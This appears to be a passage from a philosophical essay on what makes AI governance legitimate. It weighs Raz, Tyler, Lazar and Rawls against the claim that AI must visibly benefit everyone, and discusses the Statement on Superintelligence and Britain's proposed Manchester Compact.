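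On this view, authority also varies with expertise. If a pharmacologist knows more about a drug than the regulator does, the regulator has less authority over her. Similarly, an AI safety agency might have authority over most users of a model but not over an engineer who understands the model's dangers better than the agency does.

If Raz is right, premise 1 is false in the normative sense, because an authority can be legitimate even if people don't accept it. Premise 2 might still correctly describe what leads people to accept an authority.

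Many philosophers find this too generous to experts. Himma's *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right* rejects the thesis both as a reason for an individual to accept someone's authority and as a condition for a legitimate state. A financial adviser may be much better with money than her client, but that does not entitle her to run his savings against his will. The objection becomes more pressing as AI improves, because if a model made better decisions than any minister, the thesis might seem to give the model a right to rule. Raz partly answered this by arguing that on some matters it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide well, and how a society governs AI is plausibly one of them.

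### When people accept decisions that go against them

The psychologist Tom Tyler studied what makes people regard an authority as legitimate, and his results count against premise 2. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), Tyler interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents about the police and the courts in 1984, and about 800 of them again a year later. Their view of the authority depended more on whether they thought an officer or judge had treated them fairly than on whether they had got the result they wanted. People who regarded the authorities as legitimate were also more likely to say they obeyed the law.

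People used "fairly" to mean things like being able to give their side, facing a neutral decision-maker and being treated with respect. For example, software might reject two applicants for the same apartment, sending one a form email but giving the other a reason she can understand and a chance to show a person that her credit record contains a mistake. Neither gets the apartment, but Tyler's findings suggest that the second applicant is more likely to accept the decision.

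The findings have limits. Someone who already trusts the courts may remember a hearing as fairer than it was, and the second round of interviews only reduces this problem. Tyler's respondents were also judging officials they had met, whereas few people will ever deal with an AI regulator in person. And because a procedure can feel fair when it isn't, the results are evidence only about descriptive legitimacy.

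Social media may be a closer comparison. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) argues that the platforms made it much easier for people to publish and organize, yet the public still asked why a handful of companies should set the rules for speech. Meta responded by creating an Oversight Board that reviews its decisions and publishes reasoned opinions. Abiri thinks such a board can help make the way Meta moderates speech legitimate, but cannot justify Meta having that power at all.

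Abiri uses this history to recommend that legislatures and other bodies the public already recognizes make the important rules for AI, that officials explain those rules in locally familiar terms, and that people be able to get decisions reviewed and corrected. None of these recommendations requires people to benefit from AI. However, the history is an interpretation and does not isolate the cause of the anger. Some people may have turned against the platforms because of specific harms, such as bullying or false news, and might have cared much less about who made the rules if the results had been better.

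### Who is entitled to decide

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, separates three questions about any powerful system: what people use the power for, how they use it, and who they are to use it. A good answer to one does not answer the others. He argues that people have good reason to overthrow even a wise and kindly dictator, because under his rule they are not his equals and do not govern themselves together. A company whose AI benefited everybody would have a good answer to the "what" question but could still have a poor answer to the "who" question. In Lazar's view, only democratic authorization gives some people the right to govern others.

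Lazar does require a kind of visibility, in that reasonably competent citizens must be able to find out whether the people who govern them do so legitimately. He imagines a town that has a computer secretly choose 100 special litter constables at random. No record exists, so a constable who orders you to pick up a bottle can't show that she has the right to. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give her authority, because authority depends partly on whether people can know about it.

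As an example of what secrecy can hide, he cites Australia's "Robodebt" system, which automatically sent thousands of people notices that they owed the government money. A class action later revealed that the system had applied an income-averaging rule that the government was not entitled to use. People could not have learned from the notices alone that the rule was unlawful.

One objection is that results matter more than explanations. Most patients would choose a drug that works for unknown reasons over a weaker one that doctors understand. Lazar replies that medicine is unusual, because researchers can test a drug in randomized trials and a doctor generally wants what the patient wants. When a judge detains a defendant because software predicts another crime, nobody can check what the defendant would have done if released. This reply suggests that the public can safely tolerate AI it does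 not understand when independent people can measure the results and the provider has no reason to act against the user.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) grades the legitimacy of AI governance arrangements from "strong" to "failing", and usefulness does not affect the grade. The top grade requires authorization through a deliberative legislature and reasons that people with different worldviews could accept. An arrangement fails if private actors exercise something like government authority without democratic authorization.

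### Three different claims about benefits

"AI must benefit everyone" can mean that the benefits must exist, that people must share them fairly, or that people must see them. The theories give different answers for each meaning. Tyler's row concerns what people do accept, while the other rows concern what deserves acceptance.

| | Must benefits exist? | Must people share them fairly? | Must people see them? |
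|---|---|---|---|
| Simmons | Yes, for consent to bind, but they create no authority | Only if people make it a condition of consenting | People must know what they are agreeing to |
| Rawls | There must be sufficient reasons for the policy | Terms must be ones that equals could accept | People should be able to see that institutions are fair |
| Raz | Yes, in the sense of helping people act on good reasons | Not as a separate condition | No |
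| Tyler | Matters less than fair treatment | Matters less than a fair procedure | People must see that the procedure is fair |

A benefit can exist and be shared equally while almost nobody sees it. Suppose a public hospital has 1,000 patients who each wait 40 days for a scan. It buys AI scheduling software that fills cancelled appointments, which cuts everyone's wait to 25 days. The hospital publishes the scheduling rules on its website but makes no announcement. Most patients have never had a scan before, so they don't know that the wait used to be longer.

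Now suppose the hospital offers the quick appointments only through a phone app. The 600 patients who use the app wait 10 days and know why, while the 400 who don't, many of them old or poor, wait 55 days. The average wait is 28 days, still far below 40. The benefit exists and most patients see it, but it is shared unfairly.

The hospital could justify the unannounced policy to anyone who asked, but it would struggle to justify the app to a patient who now waits 15 days longer because she has no smartphone. Rawls's test therefore favors the unannounced policy, even though nobody noticed it, as long as the rules are open to inspection. If the hospital had kept the rules secret, it would have failed Lazar's publicity requirement however short the waits became. The app might well do better in a poll, and it would be the more legitimate policy if legitimacy depended on how many people see a benefit.

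The case suggests a better version of the four-step argument. AI governance is legitimate only if governments can justify it to the people who bear its burdens. A policy that leaves some occupations or towns with most of the risks and few of the gains is hard to justify to the people in them. Governments therefore owe those people a fairer share, protection from the losses, or some other answer they could reasonably accept, and they owe everyone an open account of who gains and who loses. This version does not rely on premise 2, so weak evidence that visible benefits win support does not undermine it. It also sets a stricter standard than the original, because a government cannot meet it by making people feel that they have gained.

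### Objections to relying on visible benefits

**Companies and governments can persuade people that AI has helped them, whether or not it has.** Simmons objects that on Weber's account a state could create its own legitimacy by indoctrinating people. An AI company could similarly advertise until more people believed AI had helped them. Some would be wrong, like the programmers who felt faster while working more slowly.

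Requiring benefits that people can see rules out false advertising, because a benefit must exist to be seen, but it does not rule out selective reporting. A campaign can report the 26 minutes a day that civil servants say they save with AI and leave out the jobs that their department plans to cut. Under a test that Kant proposed for politics, a policy is wrong if its backers could not carry it out after openly admitting its principle. Passing this test does not prove that a policy is right, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, but a campaign fails it if the campaign would collapse once people knew who loses. Publicizing AI's benefits is easier to defend when an independent body publishes the gains and losses together.

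**Saved time cannot make up for a catastrophic risk that people did not accept.** Suppose AI saves a worker two hours a week and she values each hour at $30, for a total of about $3,000 a year. US government departments value preventing one death at more than $10 million, so a yearly risk of death above roughly 3 in 10,000 would outweigh that benefit. If she can see the saved hours but not the risk, the visible benefit will mislead her about whether AI leaves her better off.

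Even if AI's benefits justify its risks for one person, that does not settle the matter for her neighbor. A miner who accepts a dangerous job for higher pay takes the risk alone, but if advanced AI escaped human control, it would endanger people who never used it. In November 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

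Defenders of AI development can point out that governments routinely impose risks without each person's consent, as they do with cars. But legislatures decide how much danger from cars to allow, know roughly how many people cars kill, and can change the law after seeing the results. Lazar compares authorization with consent, which is doubtful when uninformed. If experts cannot estimate the risk from a new kind of AI, the public cannot give informed authorization for it, and the fact that most people like their chatbots does not authorize it either. An error might also leave nobody able to change the law afterward.

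**The largest benefits may come later, or through science and medicine.** A cure that AI helps to find in 2035 benefits nobody in 2026. If governments had required visible benefits in advance, they would have refused most basic research. This is a strong objection to the word "until" in the fourth step, and the American surveys support it by showing that people can value a benefit they have not received. Even among people who hadn't used AI in the past month, 31% expected it to be good for medical research.

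People can accept a promise of future benefits as a justification now, but the people AI harms today may not be the ones who benefit later. A 58-year-old translator who loses her income this year gets little from a drug that arrives when she is 75, unless she needs it. Promises are also easy to make, but governments could make them more credible by attaching conditions, for example by releasing public research money only if the resulting drugs are affordable.

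**Those who gain most from AI may also have the most say in how it is governed.** Rawls argued that public deliberation must be free from "the curse of money", because organized interests that fund campaigns can distort or prevent it. He wanted public financing of elections. The people and companies that gain most from AI have the most money to spend on influencing AI policy, and giving everyone else a small share of the gains, such as an annual dividend of $118, would leave that advantage in place.

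The evidence on opinion is more mixed than this suggests. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, well-off professionals put less weight on safety than other people did, but they also had a stronger preference for governments rather than technology firms to make the rules, so they do not simply want what the industry wants. However, influence matters more than opinion here, and the survey did not measure influence.

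Despite these objections, visible benefits can still be useful, because people who see what they gain from a policy can judge it better and may be more patient with its mistakes. But each objection describes a situation in which more people could see a benefit while AI governance became no more legitimate, or less legitimate.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, released a short public statement on superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental work. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing such AI, to be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and the result controllable, and once the idea has "strong public buy-in". In *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a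 prohibition*, the institute complains that companies are pursuing dangerous technology without "broad public consent". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported that more than 50,000 people had signed, including five Nobel laureates and public figures from the left and the right.

The prohibition would be lifted only if scientists thought superintelligence was safe and the public wanted it. Benefits could help win the public over, but they could not make up for missing safety. If superintelligence became popular because AI had made everyone's work easier, the prohibition would still stay as long as scientists thought it unsafe. The statement therefore accounts for the objection about catastrophic risk in a way that premise 2 does not.

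"Buy-in" is vaguer than consent, and the statement does not define it. It could mean a majority in polls, a vote in a legislature or a referendum. Polls at the time showed support for caution. A commenter on the forum post by plex (2025), *Statement on Superintelligence*, quoted a survey in which 64% thought that superhuman AI should not be developed without proof of its safety, and only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. But if buy-in means good poll results, advertising could produce it. A vote by an informed legislature would be closer to what Rawls and Lazar require. Simmons would still object, because one group cannot consent on behalf of the people who voted no.

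It is also unclear whose agreement counts. A superintelligent system built in California could endanger people in Kenya, who have no vote in American elections. Requiring every country to agree would give each one a veto. That might be defensible when the risk is extinction, but it would be hard to justify for ordinary products.

A prohibition is also an exercise of power, so its supporters face the same tests. Someone with an incurable disease might reasonably ask why other people's fears should delay a treatment. The signatories could answer that she is exposed to the danger too, that other AI research can continue, and that the prohibition ends once its conditions are met. Whether she could reasonably reject that answer depends on the size of the risk and how much medicine would lose without superintelligence, and experts disagree about both.

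### The Manchester Compact

Britain's proposal gives benefits a more explicit place. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, which Britain hopes to reach during its presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails":

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
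- Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine and kept away from people who would misuse it.

Independent checks and openness about risks would help meet Lazar's publicity requirement, because citizens cannot judge how well anyone governs AI if only the developers know what has gone wrong. Burnham also said that elected governments serving the public must shape AI's future, which answers the "who" question much as Lazar does.

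Only the fourth guardrail mentions benefits. It could mean that governments earn the public's confidence by making AI improve medicine, or that they raise confidence by telling people it will. Reassuring people this way is harder under the other guardrails, because a government that reports incidents promptly will sometimes have to give people bad news about AI. If people stayed confident after such reports, their confidence would be better evidence of legitimacy than if they had never seen any.

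The fourth guardrail emphasizes science and medicine, which could benefit people in every occupation, though patients may never connect those benefits with AI. None of the guardrails requires fair sharing, so a government could satisfy all four while most of the money from AI went to a few companies and clerks and truck drivers bore the losses. Rawls's test would require more for those workers. Governments could provide it through their own tax and employment laws, but the compact as proposed would not oblige them to.

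An agreement among G20 governments would also not show that the people it covers had authorized it. Most countries have no seat of their own in the G20, and some members, such as China and Saudi Arabia, do not choose their national leaders in free elections. The agreement might still be valuable, and on Raz's view it could even have authority if it protected people better than their own countries could.

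Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the British government wants international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger domestic oversight. A British law alone cannot control a model trained abroad, so ministers have a practical reason to wait. But waiting means they would negotiate the main principles before the country's elected legislature had voted on a dedicated law.
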